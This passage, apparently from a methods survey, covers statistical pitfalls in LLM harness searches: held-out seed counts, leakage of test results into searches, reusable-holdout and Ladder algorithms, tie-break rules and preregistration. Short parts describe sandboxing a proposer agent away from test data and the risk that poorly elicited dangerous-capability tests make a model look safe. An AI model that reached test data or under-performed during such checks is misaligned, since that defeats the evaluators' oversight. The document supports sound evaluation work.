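Che and colleagues did not use a validation set. A validation set matters most when the proposer reads many of the development records. It helps little when candidates come from random search, which ignores earlier results. In that case, scoring every candidate on all the available seeds is better.

A validation set has to come out of the same seed budget. Splitting 12 seeds per candidate into two equal sets makes each set's standard error about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all 12. There is little evidence that splitting is worthwhile for language-model searches. When Hu and Tang took the proposer's examples from a separate pool, the bias fell by less than the noise in their experiment.

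Validating only a shortlist takes fewer rollouts. Running 20 candidates on ten validation seeds takes 200 rollouts, while running only the four with the best development scores takes 40. However, the shortlist may leave out the best candidate. The highest validation score also cannot replace the held-out score, because it is still biased upward. If all four candidates have a true win rate of 0.5, the highest of their scores on ten seeds overestimates that rate by about 0.16 on average.

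Eggensperger and colleagues recommend running the configurator several times, using the training set to choose among the resulting configurations, and testing only the chosen one.

### How many seeds to hold out

In a seeded game, new seeds are free and only the rollouts cost money. The table shows how precision depends on the number of rollouts for a harness that wins about half its games, with one rollout per seed. The third column is the standard error of the winner's gain over the baseline harness, assuming the two harnesses' results on the same seed are independent. The last column is twice that, which is roughly the smallest gain that can be distinguished from noise.

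| Held-out seeds | Standard error of one win rate | Standard error of the gain | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.07 |

If both harnesses play the same seeds and the same ones are hard for both, the estimate of the gain is more precise. In the game with 80% and 20% seeds, its standard error on 30 seeds is 0.10, compared with 0.13 when each harness plays a separate set of seeds.

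Thirty seeds were more than enough to confirm the average gain of 0.41 in Liar's Dice, but they would have been too few to confirm a gain of 0.10, which may be more typical once a harness is already good.

Each extra development seed requires one rollout for every candidate, whereas each extra held-out seed requires only two, one for the winner and one for the baseline. This is a good reason to use few seeds for search and many for final evaluation. With the same number of rollouts as the 60 used for development in a Balatro search, Che and colleagues could have run both harnesses on 30 held-out seeds.

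They could have measured performance on held-out seeds more precisely with the same 15 final rollouts per harness, only six of which were on held-out seeds. In the game with 80% and 20% seeds, three rollouts on each of two seeds give a standard error of 0.27, while one rollout on each of 15 held-out seeds gives 0.13. They kept to five seeds because the public benchmark BalatroBench uses those five, and they describe the small samples as an engineering trade-off. Replaying the development seeds also let them compare the gains on development and held-out seeds.

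In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) measured how often experiments with few runs rank algorithms wrongly. They ran four learning algorithms 250 times with every setting in six small environments to establish the right ranking, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. With three runs per setting, the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly 47% of the time on Acrobot and 54% on CliffWorld. With 30 runs the figures were 22% and 14%, and with 100 runs they were 1% and 0%. On Cartpole, 7% of rankings were wrong with three runs and none with ten. The simulated papers used the same runs to tune each algorithm, so these errors include bad choices of settings as well as noisy final scores. Patterson and colleagues recommend fewer than 30 runs per setting for tuning and many more, for example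 100, for re-evaluating the chosen setting.

Eggensperger and colleagues suggest using about 50 instances for development if they are all alike, and at least 300, preferably more than 1,000, if they are varied. Three or five seeds are far fewer, but a solver run usually takes much less compute than a long game played by a language model.

Some benchmarks already divide their seeds. *WorkArena++* (2024), a set of office tasks for agents that use a web browser, reserves seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation and leaves all others for tuning. Each seed generates a collection of tasks, so ten seeds can produce many episodes. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 generated decision tasks, has 25 evaluation seeds per task and difficulty level. That makes 3,700 episodes in total, but for one task at one level, the standard error of a win rate near one half is 0.10. Agentick's documentation page *Experiments*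 also lists 2,000 training seeds per task and level. The software derives both lists from a hash function, so researchers don't have to maintain them by hand. However, anyone can generate the evaluation seeds, so the separation depends on users not training on them.

### What each kind of split supports

Results on held-out seeds of one game support a claim about new episodes of that game. The Slay the Spire 2 result covers one version, one character and one difficulty setting. Che and colleagues ran a separate search in each game, so their results suggest that the search method works in more than one game but don't show whether a harness found in one game helps in another.

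Holding out tasks supports a broader claim than holding out only seeds. In Evo-Bench, the final evaluation uses questions and office assignments that the search never saw, but both sets draw on the same five source benchmarks. The harness written by GPT-5.6 Sol exploits this overlap by identifying the kind of task and applying different instructions to each, with separate procedures for two of the office benchmarks. Those procedures work on held-out tasks from the same sources, but the split doesn't test whether they would help on tasks from another source. That test would require withholding an entire benchmark from the search.

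*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) tests new seeds and new games separately within one experiment, though it trains a model rather than searching for a harness. It uses Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their levels from seeds. The paper trains the model on 200 seeds in each of 12 games, then evaluates it on those seeds, on unseen seeds in the same games, and on the four remaining games. A drop from seen to unseen seeds would indicate fitting to the seeds, and a further drop on the four new games would indicate fitting to the 12 training games.

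A harness that fails on new seeds is unlikely to do well on new tasks, as Eggensperger and colleagues argue for solver settings. But a harness that does well on new seeds may still fail on new tasks. Patterson and colleagues found that a standard algorithm looked reliable when they tuned it separately for each of six environments, but it did worse than random play in two of them when they used one setting for all six.

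The sample size also depends on the claim. Thirty seeds of Liar's Dice provide 30 observations of how a harness plays that game, but only one of how it copes with a new game. Similarly, Evo-Bench's 448 tasks come from only five sources. Adding seeds of the same game or tasks from the same sources makes the estimate of performance on them more precise, but provides almost no information about performance on new games or sources.

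### Guidance for tests of dangerous capabilities

Safety evaluators face a related problem when they try to find out what a model could do if misused. A simple prompt may not bring out all its abilities, so they first improve the prompts, tools and surrounding code, which is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a July 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends avoiding data leakage and properly accounting for differences between training and test data, but does not set out how to divide tasks.

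METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, gives an example protocol in which evaluators improve the agent on development tasks and then run it on test tasks. METR suggests starting with its public tasks for development and its non-public tasks for the test. It also expects that teams will want to write extra "train" tasks to raise the development score without overfitting to the development tasks.

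In companion guidelines, METR (2024) lists a development score far above the test score as a warning sign. In a harness competition, the concern is that the published score is too high, but in a safety test, an agent overfitted to the development tasks may do worse on the test tasks than the model is capable of, which could make a dangerous model look safe. METR therefore advises evaluators who suspect overfitting to also test a less heavily tuned version.

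For the same reason, METR allows repairs during the final test that a strict held-out protocol would forbid. If a run fails because of a software bug, a refusal or another fault that a little more work would clearly fix, evaluators may correct the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They must still count failures that reflect a real lack of ability as failures. These repairs deliberately raise the score, which makes it a biased estimate of the tested agent's performance. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with this method when it published them.

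## What must be hidden from the search, and can held-out seeds be used again?

A held-out score is unbiased only if results on the held-out seeds had no influence on which harness the researcher submits. Hiding those seeds from the proposer is not enough. In the dice game, suppose the proposer sees only seeds 1 to 4 and writes ten candidates, and a script then submits whichever scores best on seeds 9 to 20. The published score is again the highest of ten noisy scores. So until the choice is final, the researcher must not see the held-out results, and neither the selection rule nor the decision to stop the search can depend on them.

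In practice, this can mean keeping the test data out of several parts of the process. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) searched for better procedures for designing gravitational-wave detectors, using a library of 15,409 past designs, and tested the result on eight detector layouts. They kept the eight layouts out of the library, the retrieval of similar designs, the choice of baselines, the search and the choice between models. They also never fed the test results back into the search.

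### How held-out results get into a search

Held-out results can leak into the search most directly through a shared archive. Meta-Harness's proposer can read whatever the evaluation software saves in its archive. If a researcher tests an interim winner on the held-out seeds and the software saves the scores and game records there, the proposer can read them in the next round. Che and colleagues used an archive that held scores and records from development seeds only.

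Material from outside the search can contain the same information. Che and colleagues gave the proposer recordings of successful human runs, some with the players' comments on their decisions. All of these recordings came from development seeds. A recording from a held-out seed would show what its shops sell and which purchases led to a win, and the proposer could write this into the harness. Che and colleagues used human games on the held-out Balatro seeds only after the search, to compare how people and agents managed their money.

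Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, mention a less obvious way for held-out data to influence the search: checking a stopping condition on it. For example, a researcher might plot the held-out win rate after every round and submit the harness from the round where it peaks. The algorithm of Kim and colleagues described earlier works this way. If ten successive harnesses all have a true win rate of 0.5, and their results on 30 seeds are independent, the peak will average 0.64.

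Held-out results can also influence a search through the researcher's decisions. After a poor held-out result, a researcher may naturally change the proposer's instructions and run the search again. Suppose the search never improves anything, so the new harness and the baseline each have a 50% chance of winning any game. If each plays 30 games, the new harness will still win at least four more than the baseline about 18% of the time. A researcher who repeats the search and the test until this happens has a 64% chance of seeing it within five attempts.

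Reporting only the best of several searches is misleading for the same reason, even if the researcher planned them all in advance. Publishing only the best of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' three searches would have suggested a typical gain of 12.2 puzzles instead of 9.9. Repeating a search is good practice as long as the report includes every result. *HarnessOpt-Bench*, for example, runs each combination of model and coding software three times on each task and publishes the average.

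### Restrictions built into the environment

A researcher can tell a proposer not to look at the test data, but readers then have to trust that it complied. HarnessOpt-Bench removes the need for trust by controlling what the proposer can request and what it receives. In this benchmark, the proposer runs the whole search, deciding which candidates to evaluate, on which cases, and which one to submit.

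Each task has three fixed sets of cases. Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, has 17 development, 36 validation and 36 test cases.

| Set | What the proposer may request | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Up to 100 evaluations, covering at most four times the number of cases in the set | The inputs, the outcome of each case and the full records |
| Validation | The same limits | Only an average score |
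| Test | Nothing | Nothing during the search |

The proposer can read the evaluation results but can't change them. The software saves every candidate as a permanent version. When the proposer nominates one, the search ends, and a separate server runs that candidate three times on each test case. The server's score is compared with a baseline that the developers measured in advance, also over three runs.

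HarnessOpt-Bench keeps the test data, the passwords for the model providers and the software that enforces the limits outside the proposer's sandbox. It describes these restrictions as "properties of the environment rather than instructions".

The rule for the validation set is a compromise. An average score lets the proposer rank its candidates, but it doesn't show which cases failed or why, so the proposer has little to fit a harness to. The limit on cases also means that a proposer that always runs the full validation set gets only four averages. The best of these is still biased upward, as most of the benchmark's runs showed.

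This design controls the proposer, the selection and the stopping decision within a single run, but not what people do after they see the test scores. The developers warn that repeated development and validation feedback may reward strategies that suit one fixed evaluation, and they suggest varying the cases and tool behavior from run to run.

A simpler safeguard is to create the test data after the search. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), an agent searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The researchers assembled the test data, which covered 2017 to 2025, only after the search ended, so the agent couldn't find it in its workspace. They also recommend switching off internet access during a search, because an agent could download public data itself. With seeded games, the researcher can freeze the winning harness and then draw the held-out seeds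 at random.

### How much can a few bits of information matter?

A researcher who has already looked at some held-out results, or wants to use them for one more decision, can apply a simple bound to see how much a held-out score can still be trusted.

Start with a harness that someone chose without any held-out information, and suppose each seed gives a score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average over n independent seeds is likely to be from the harness's true expected score. The chance of an error of ε or more is at most

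2 · exp(−2nε²)

Now suppose that T bits of information about the held-out results influenced the choice. T bits can take 2^T different values, and each value would have led to one particular harness. (If the search involves chance, imagine fixing all its random draws first.) So before anyone draws the held-out seeds, there is already a list of at most 2^T harnesses that could end up as the winner. The chance that at least one of them gets a misleading score is at most the sum of the individual chances:

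2^T · 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( (T ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The winner's held-out score is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version that covers any kind of misleading result and requires no assumption about how the data arise.

The table shows ε for δ = 0.05.

| Bits used | 5 seeds | 30 seeds | 1,000 seeds | 10,000 seeds |
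|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10 | above 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 50 | above 1 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The answer to "did it beat the baseline?" is one bit. The number of wins in 30 games has 31 possible values, or just under five bits, and the list of which games were won is 30 bits. A full game record can contain thousands of bits. If the researcher used the held-out results only to pick the best of four finished searches, the choice is two bits, however many games the researcher looked at, because only four harnesses could have been picked.

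A single yes-or-no answer therefore raises the error limit only slightly, even with 30 seeds. Two such answers per round over ten rounds of search add up to 20 bits, which raises the limit on 30 seeds to 0.54.

The bound assumes that the search uses the information in the worst possible way, so the actual error is usually much smaller. It also assumes independent seeds, so replaying the same seed doesn't increase n. The limits are twice as large for the difference between two harnesses on the same seeds, because that difference can range from −1 to 1.

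### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues showed how a holdout set can fail when an analyst keeps consulting it. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 features of random noise and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time.

The simulated analyst kept the features whose correlations with the label were strong enough in both the training and holdout sets and had the same sign in each. The classifier then took a vote among the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on fresh data.

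The analyst had in effect used the holdout set to answer one yes-or-no question for each of the 10,000 features. The bound allows an error of up to 0.59 after 10,000 bits of answers, and the actual error was about 0.13.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can study the training data freely. To check a result, such as a classifier's accuracy, the analyst submits it to the algorithm, which does the following:

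1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between the two with a threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
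5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single holdout example can affect the answers, so the analyst can't gradually learn the peculiarities of the holdout set. Results that don't overfit don't use up any of the budget, so the analyst can ask a very large number of questions. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with a threshold of 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 of the features carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

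The method needs far more data than a harness search has. For 20 questions, an error of at most 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the paper's theorem requires about 1.1 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say that these constants are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment worked with far fewer examples. But 30 seeds would be too few even with looser settings. If a harness wins half its games on all kinds of seeds, its score on five development seeds will differ from its score on 30 held-out seeds by more than 0.04 about 85% of the time through luck alone, so nearly every candidate would use up some of the budget, whether or not it was overfitted.

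### The Ladder, and feedback without scores

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem. Participants submit predictions, see their score on a public leaderboard, adjust their models and submit again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note that organizers usually responded by rounding the scores or limiting how often people could submit, without much theory to say how well this worked. Their own algorithm shows a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best:

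1. The organizer chooses a step size, say 0.1.
2. For each submission, the algorithm computes the score on the holdout data.
3. If the score beats the participant's displayed best by more than the step size, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and displays it.
4. Otherwise, the display doesn't change.

If a participant's displayed score is 0.5, a submission that scores 0.57 leaves it unchanged, and one that scores 0.63 raises it to 0.6. Participants therefore can't collect small, lucky improvements one at a time. Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed scores stay accurate even when participants adapt their submissions to them, and tested the algorithm on submissions from a Kaggle competition.

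The information bound helps explain why the Ladder works. Suppose a search makes 20 submissions on 30 held-out seeds. If it sees every win count, it receives up to 99 bits. With a Ladder step of 0.1, the displayed score can rise at most ten times, which allows only about 30 million possible sequences of displayed scores, or 25 bits. After 25 bits, the error limit is 0.03 with 10,000 seeds and 0.59 with 30. The Ladder therefore reduces the leak a lot, but with 30 seeds the bound still guarantees almost nothing.

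The guarantee also weakens if one person has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, to keep the error below ε, the holdout set has to grow roughly in proportion to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. So even with a single account, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a holdout set used once. A research group that runs several searches against the same held-out seeds, each with its own running best, is much like a participant with several accounts.

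*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies limited feedback to systems that improve themselves. In its method, REUSE, the proposer learns only whether a candidate replaced the current version, and never sees a score. A candidate replaces the current version only if it passes a statistical test on a fixed evaluation set. The test gets stricter as the search goes on, because the method divides its permitted error among all possible histories of decisions, and the number of histories grows.

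They tested this on searches for better classifiers, with 200 rounds, up to eight candidates per round and a fixed set of 2,000 evaluation examples. Over 30 searches, keeping the best-scoring candidate each round led to about 390 replacements, of which 75 were not real improvements when measured on separate data. REUSE made about 96 replacements, all real improvements. The final classifiers gained nearly the same amount, 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points. A simpler correction, which divides the permitted error equally among all comparisons and ignores adaptation, also made no false replacements but gained only 2.35 points. So the experiment shows that strict tests prevent false replacements, but not that adaptation caused them.

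With 30 seeds, REUSE would rarely accept a candidate. Suppose each round has two candidates, the permitted error is 5%, and half of that is allocated to the test. In the first round, a candidate would have to win at least nine seeds that the current harness loses, without losing any that the current harness wins. By the tenth round, after one replacement, it would have to win 20 such seeds. With five seeds, no candidate could pass.

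### Evidence that reuse does less harm than feared

In practice, reusing a test set many times has often led to less overfitting than theory would suggest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) collected new test images by the original procedure, after researchers had compared classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for years. The classifiers were less accurate on the new images, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. If the leading classifiers had merely fitted the old test set, they should have lost their lead. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public scores that Kaggle participants see during a competition with their final scores on hidden data, and found little overfitting in most competitions.

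Sun and colleagues' own results also suggest that the bias is fairly small. Keeping the best candidate on the same 2,000 examples for 200 rounds overstated the final gain by only 0.43 percentage points.

One explanation is that successful methods tend to be simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that do machine-learning research. One agent searched for a good model using a validation set. A fresh agent then received the training data and a very short description of the first agent's method, and tried to match its performance. When Bertran and colleagues deliberately made the first agent overfit, the second could not reproduce its results from a short description. In terms of the bound, a search that ends in a method describable in a few words can't have absorbed much information about the validation set, because there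 are few such methods.

There is good reason to doubt that these findings carry over to harness searches with five or thirty seeds, mainly because the samples are so small. If ten candidates are equally good and each wins half its games, picking the one with the highest score overstates its win rate by 0.14 on 30 seeds, but by less than 0.01 on 10,000. Reusing held-out data did little harm on ImageNet, but it could easily produce the entire reported gain in a small game experiment.

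Simplicity also gives less protection with so few seeds. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry almost 17 bits. A single such token would raise the error limit on 30 seeds to 0.50, whereas ten would raise it to only 0.08 on 10,000 examples.

A Kaggle participant sees one score per submission, while a harness proposer typically reads complete game records. If held-out records get into the archive, the proposer gets far more information than a leaderboard score would give it, and a harness is long enough to contain instructions that suit only those games.

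### New seeds are usually cheap

The reusable holdout and the Ladder are designed for data that are hard to replace, such as images that people have to label, whereas new seeds are free. Reusing old seeds saves only the baseline's rollouts, because a new winner has to play its own games either way. In Balatro, running the baseline on 30 new seeds would cost about $64, half as much as the development games of a typical search.

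If a held-out result has influenced any decision, the simplest solution is to move those seeds to the development set and draw new ones for the next test. The old seeds are still useful for development, and their records may help the proposer.

Sun and colleagues point out that picking the best of several candidates and testing many times both produce errors, even when every test uses new seeds. A researcher who runs five searches, tests each winner on its own 30 new seeds and publishes the highest score will still overstate that winner's performance. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses both problems with a method for deciding which of its own changes an agent should adopt. The method requires each candidate to be final before anyone collects a fresh test sample, and it divides the permitted error among the candidates. For five winners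 on 30 seeds each, this division raises the limit only from 0.25 to 0.30.

Not every benchmark can produce new cases so easily. People have to write and check each command-line task in Terminal-Bench, and a shared benchmark like BalatroBench uses the same five seeds for everyone so that results are comparable. Che and colleagues have published scores for the two held-out Balatro seeds, so anyone who chooses a method because of those scores has used the seeds for selection. A public benchmark may also have been in the proposer's training data. A researcher can run a new harness on the five shared seeds to compare it with published results, and measure its gain on new seeds.

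## How should the winner be chosen, and what should break a tie?

If the held-out seeds are only for measurement, the researcher has to choose the winner from development results. A selection rule is the written procedure for that choice. A rule such as "take the highest development score" also needs a way to break ties, because with few seeds several candidates often share the highest score.

### What a selection rule has to state

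For the dice game, a complete rule could be:

1. The score is the average number of points per game.
2. Each candidate plays seeds 5 to 8 once.
3. The baseline harness and every candidate that starts without an error are eligible.
4. A game that stops because of a fault in the harness counts as zero points. If the model provider's service fails, the researcher replays the game on the same seed.
5. If the baseline shares the highest score, it wins. Otherwise the candidate that the proposer wrote first wins.
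6. The search ends after 20 candidates.

Every candidate has to play the same number of games, because extreme scores are more likely in a short test. The Liar's Dice searches of Che and colleagues mixed tests on five and ten seeds. A candidate that truly wins half its games has a 19% chance of scoring 0.8 or more on five seeds, but only a 5% chance on ten. Ranking these scores together favors the candidates with the shorter test. *QueenBee* (2026), which searches for good ways to organize a team of agents, partly corrects for this problem. When it screens old candidates, it shrinks their measured gains over the starting design so that a lucky score on a few tasks doesn't dominate.

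The baseline should be eligible to win, since otherwise the search must replace it even if every other candidate is worse. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had language models write a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and then revise it twice. The models could have left their harness unchanged, but in 27 runs they never did. When Lehmann and Vahdati picked the version with the highest development score from each run, the original won nine times. This reduced the number of runs that ended below the original on held-out games from 12 to 5, compared with always using the last revision.

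How a researcher counts failed games can change a score a lot. Suppose a harness wins three of five games and crashes in the other two. Its score is 0.6 if crashes count as losses and 1.0 if the researcher leaves them out. Replaying games can also inflate a score. If a researcher finds a technical excuse to replay every loss once, a harness with a true win rate of 0.5 will appear to win 75% of its games.

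Lehmann and Vahdati allowed a new attempt at building a harness only after failures outside the model's control, such as a lost connection to the model provider. Syntax errors and misuse of the game interface counted against the model. Their logs record 2,130 attempts at 2,025 games. In the 63 games with more than one attempt, exactly one attempt finished cleanly, so nobody picked the better of two clean scores. However, 45 of the 105 interrupted attempts have no logged reason, and the harness may have caused some of those interruptions.

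The selection rule should also cover missing data. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) describes a way to pick one of several patches a coding agent wrote for the same software issue. An attempt without the necessary data gets a score of minus infinity, so it can win only if every other attempt lacks the data too.

The stopping point matters because a researcher who can end the search at any time can end it when a favored candidate happens to lead. A researcher who keeps searching until some candidate wins all five development games will eventually get a perfect score. If every candidate has a true win rate of 0.5, this takes 32 candidates on average.

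### How often candidates tie

In the earlier example, 20 candidates each win half their games on average and are tested on five seeds. The chance of a tie for first place is one minus the chance that a single candidate has the highest score.

A candidate wins all five games with probability 1/32, and is alone at the top if the other 19 all win four or fewer. Any of the 20 could be that candidate, so the probability of a sole winner with five wins is

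20 · (1/32) · (31/32)^19 = 0.342

A candidate wins exactly four games with probability 5/32, and another candidate wins three or fewer with probability 26/32. The probability of a sole winner with four wins is therefore

20 · (5/32) · (26/32)^19 = 0.060

A sole winner with three wins or fewer is unlikely enough to ignore. Overall, the chance of a sole winner is about 40%, so at least two candidates tie for first place about 60% of the time. A tie involves 3.4 candidates on average.

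With three seeds, the chance of a tie rises to 80%, and it is still 34% with 20 seeds and 17% with 100. Ties are rarer if candidates differ a lot in quality, or if the score is a number of points instead of a win or a loss. But real searches can produce even larger ties than this example. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), which studies how to choose the tasks for scoring candidate harnesses, includes text-classification searches that used only 7% of available tasks. In those searches, 13 to 16 of the 60 candidates shared the highest score.

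Without a tie-break rule, a researcher may run all the tied candidates on the held-out seeds and submit the best one, since the development scores don't favor any of them. This uses the held-out scores for selection, which biases the winner's score upward. If three tied candidates all have a true win rate of 0.5, the best of their scores on 30 held-out seeds will overstate that rate by about 0.08 on average. With 15 tied candidates, the figure is about 0.16.

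A researcher could also break the tie by personal preference without looking at any held-out results. The winner's held-out score would then be unbiased, but readers couldn't check that the researcher hadn't looked.

### Comparing tie-breaks

Tie-breaks that ignore the held-out scores differ in which candidate they pick, how much compute they use and how much they depend on luck in the development games.

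| Tie-break | Extra rollouts | What it favors | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current harness | None | Stability | Missing a small improvement |
| Earlier candidate | None | Less fitting to the development records | Order may be arbitrary within a batch |
| Cheaper candidate | None | Short prompts and few model calls | Low cost may not mean good play |
| Second development metric | None | Whatever the metric measures | Same lucky games as the main score |
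| More development rollouts | Many | The better candidate, if the gap is large | Another tie |
| Random draw | None | Nothing | Drawing again until a favorite wins |

When a new harness ties with the baseline, keeping the baseline is sensible because nobody wrote it to do well on the development seeds. Part of the new harness's score may come from fitting to those seeds. The same reasoning favors earlier candidates over later ones, since the proposer had read fewer records when it wrote the earlier ones.

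*Task-CoEvolve* provides some evidence for this. Its standard rule breaks ties in favor of the earliest candidate. When ties went to the latest candidate instead, held-out accuracy in the 7% condition fell from 45.2% to 41.8% for one search method and from 47.0% to 45.6% for another. These averages come from only three runs per method, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's own method avoids ties by estimating scores on a continuous scale, but a difference in the third decimal place may still be noise.

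In one Liar's Dice search by Che and colleagues, two candidates tied with a development reward of 0.700. GPT-5.4 was playing against itself in the version of the game where the first challenge ends the match. Che and colleagues write that a tie-break declared in advance selected the later candidate and did not use held-out performance. They don't state the criterion, or when and where they declared it. The later candidate may have won because it was later, or because it did better on another development measure. If they used only development data, the held-out result is sound either way, but another team could not apply the same rule without knowing the criterion.

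Their rule for Balatro is clearer. The harness with the highest average final round on the three development seeds wins, and completion rate, the share of games played to the end, breaks ties. The tie-break needs no extra rollouts because the same ones supply both numbers. A full game has 24 rounds, so a harness that finishes two games and loses the third in round 9 averages 19 rounds, as does one that loses in round 19 every time. The tie-break selects the first harness, which is reasonable if finishing is the goal, although with one rollout per seed it may only have been luckier. Che and colleagues don't specify what happens if the completion rates are also equal, or whether the baseline was eligible to win.

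Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, use cost as the second criterion. Their method searches over six parts of a harness, such as its memory and its use of tools, and ranks the results by

( average reward, − average number of tokens )

in lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary. A harness with a higher average reward always wins, however many tokens it uses, and token use matters only when rewards are equal. The starting harness is in the comparison. Huang and colleagues also log the number of model calls and the running time, but neither affects the choice, and they calculate the cost in dollars only afterwards. They chose tokens because every run reports them and because running time is less stable. Token averages are almost never exactly equal, so this rule will nearly always name one winner.

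They are less precise about which data they use for selection. Their formula averages over the search tasks, but their description of the experiments refers to selection "by validation". The only split they describe divides the tasks 80/20 between search and evaluation.

Running more development rollouts is the most direct way to find the better candidate, but it is expensive for a small gain. Suppose two tied candidates have true win rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and each plays ten new development seeds. The better one comes out ahead 59% of the time, the worse one comes out ahead 25% of the time, and they tie again 16% of the time. If a coin flip settles the remaining ties, the researcher picks the better candidate 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip alone. The 20 extra rollouts raise the expected win rate of the chosen candidate by less than 0.02, and in Balatro they would cost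 about $43. Extra rollouts help more when the gap between the candidates is larger or many candidates are tied.

At the end of a search, *QueenBee* runs the strongest candidates repeatedly on the same independent validation tasks, ranks them by average quality and favors the cheaper candidate when quality is comparable. The component that plans new designs has no access to these results. A rule like this needs a number for "comparable", such as a difference of less than two points. Otherwise the researcher can decide after seeing the results whether cost should count.

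Exact ties need a definition too, because computers round decimals, and two averages that should be equal can differ in the last digits. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* treats scores within 10^-9 of each other as equal and then picks the lowest-numbered attempt. The attempt numbers are fixed in advance and don't depend on the content of the patches. A list of criteria should always end with a rule like this, or with a random draw from a generator whose seed is already on record, so that it always produces a single winner.

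### How a reader can check that the rule came first

It is hard to verify that a selection rule was declared in advance without a dated record. Git, the most common version-control software, can provide one. Each saved change (a commit) has an identifying code that depends on the commits before it. If the commit with the held-out results descends from the commit with the selection rule, the rule was in the project's history first. A researcher could still rebuild a private history, or look at results before saving them. A stronger method is to publish the rule, or just its commit's identifying code, before drawing the held-out seeds.

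Lehmann and Vahdati used their version history to show that their selection rule came too late to count as a prediction. They ran 24 of their 27 runs between 17 and 28 August 2026 and tabulated the held-out scores on 31 August. Their rule picks the version with the highest development score and breaks ties in favor of the earlier version. It first appears on 3 September, in a commit that descends from the one with the held-out table and already labels the rule a post hoc diagnostic. A plan from 17 August fixed the prompts, the number of runs and the policy on replacing failed runs, but contained no selection rule.

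Researchers who set a rule late may have tried several and kept the one with the best held-out result. Lehmann and Vahdati report that their code and notes contain no other rule based on development scores, and that this one has not changed since. The remaining three runs took place after 3 September and could have served as a fresh test, but they used a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, whose final harnesses already averaged 94 points out of 100. The rule added only 0.08 points in those runs, which is weak evidence for or against it.

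Lehmann and Vahdati also tested how much the rule depends on particular development games by leaving out one game at a time and repeating the selection. On the held-out games, the selected versions scored 4.53 points higher than the originals when all five development games were used, and 3.95 to 4.16 points higher when one was left out. The advantage over always using the last revision was less certain. It was 1.72 points with all five games and 1.15 to 1.36 points with four, and the 95% interval included zero in four of the five selections made with four games.

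The selection rule did worse with fewer development games. When it used only one, the average gain over the original harness across the five possible choices of game was 2.64 points, and the rule did slightly worse than always taking the last revision. All the harnesses had already been revised using all five games, so this analysis tests only the selection step. It also can't show whether the researchers would have proposed a different rule if the held-out results had looked different.

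### Choosing which version to extend

A search also selects a parent, the existing version it starts from, before writing each new candidate. The highest-scoring version so far may not be the best parent, because it could have little room left to improve.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested how well existing rules choose parents. They used two benchmarks, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of customer-service tasks for a bank, and two types of harness. For each of the four combinations, they took the final agents from four different search methods as possible parents. One standard procedure then wrote three new candidates from each parent, 48 in total. The best parent in each group of four was the one with the largest value of

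average test score of its three new candidates − its own test score

with eight runs per test task. Wang and colleagues then calculated how often three existing rules would have picked that parent. One rule takes the highest validation score. Another samples parents at random but gives higher scores more weight and often-used parents less. The third samples from the parents that hold the best score on at least one task. The table shows the average for the three rules. Random choice would be right 25% of the time.

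| Benchmark | MiniSWE harness | Codex harness |
|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.5% | 55.7% |

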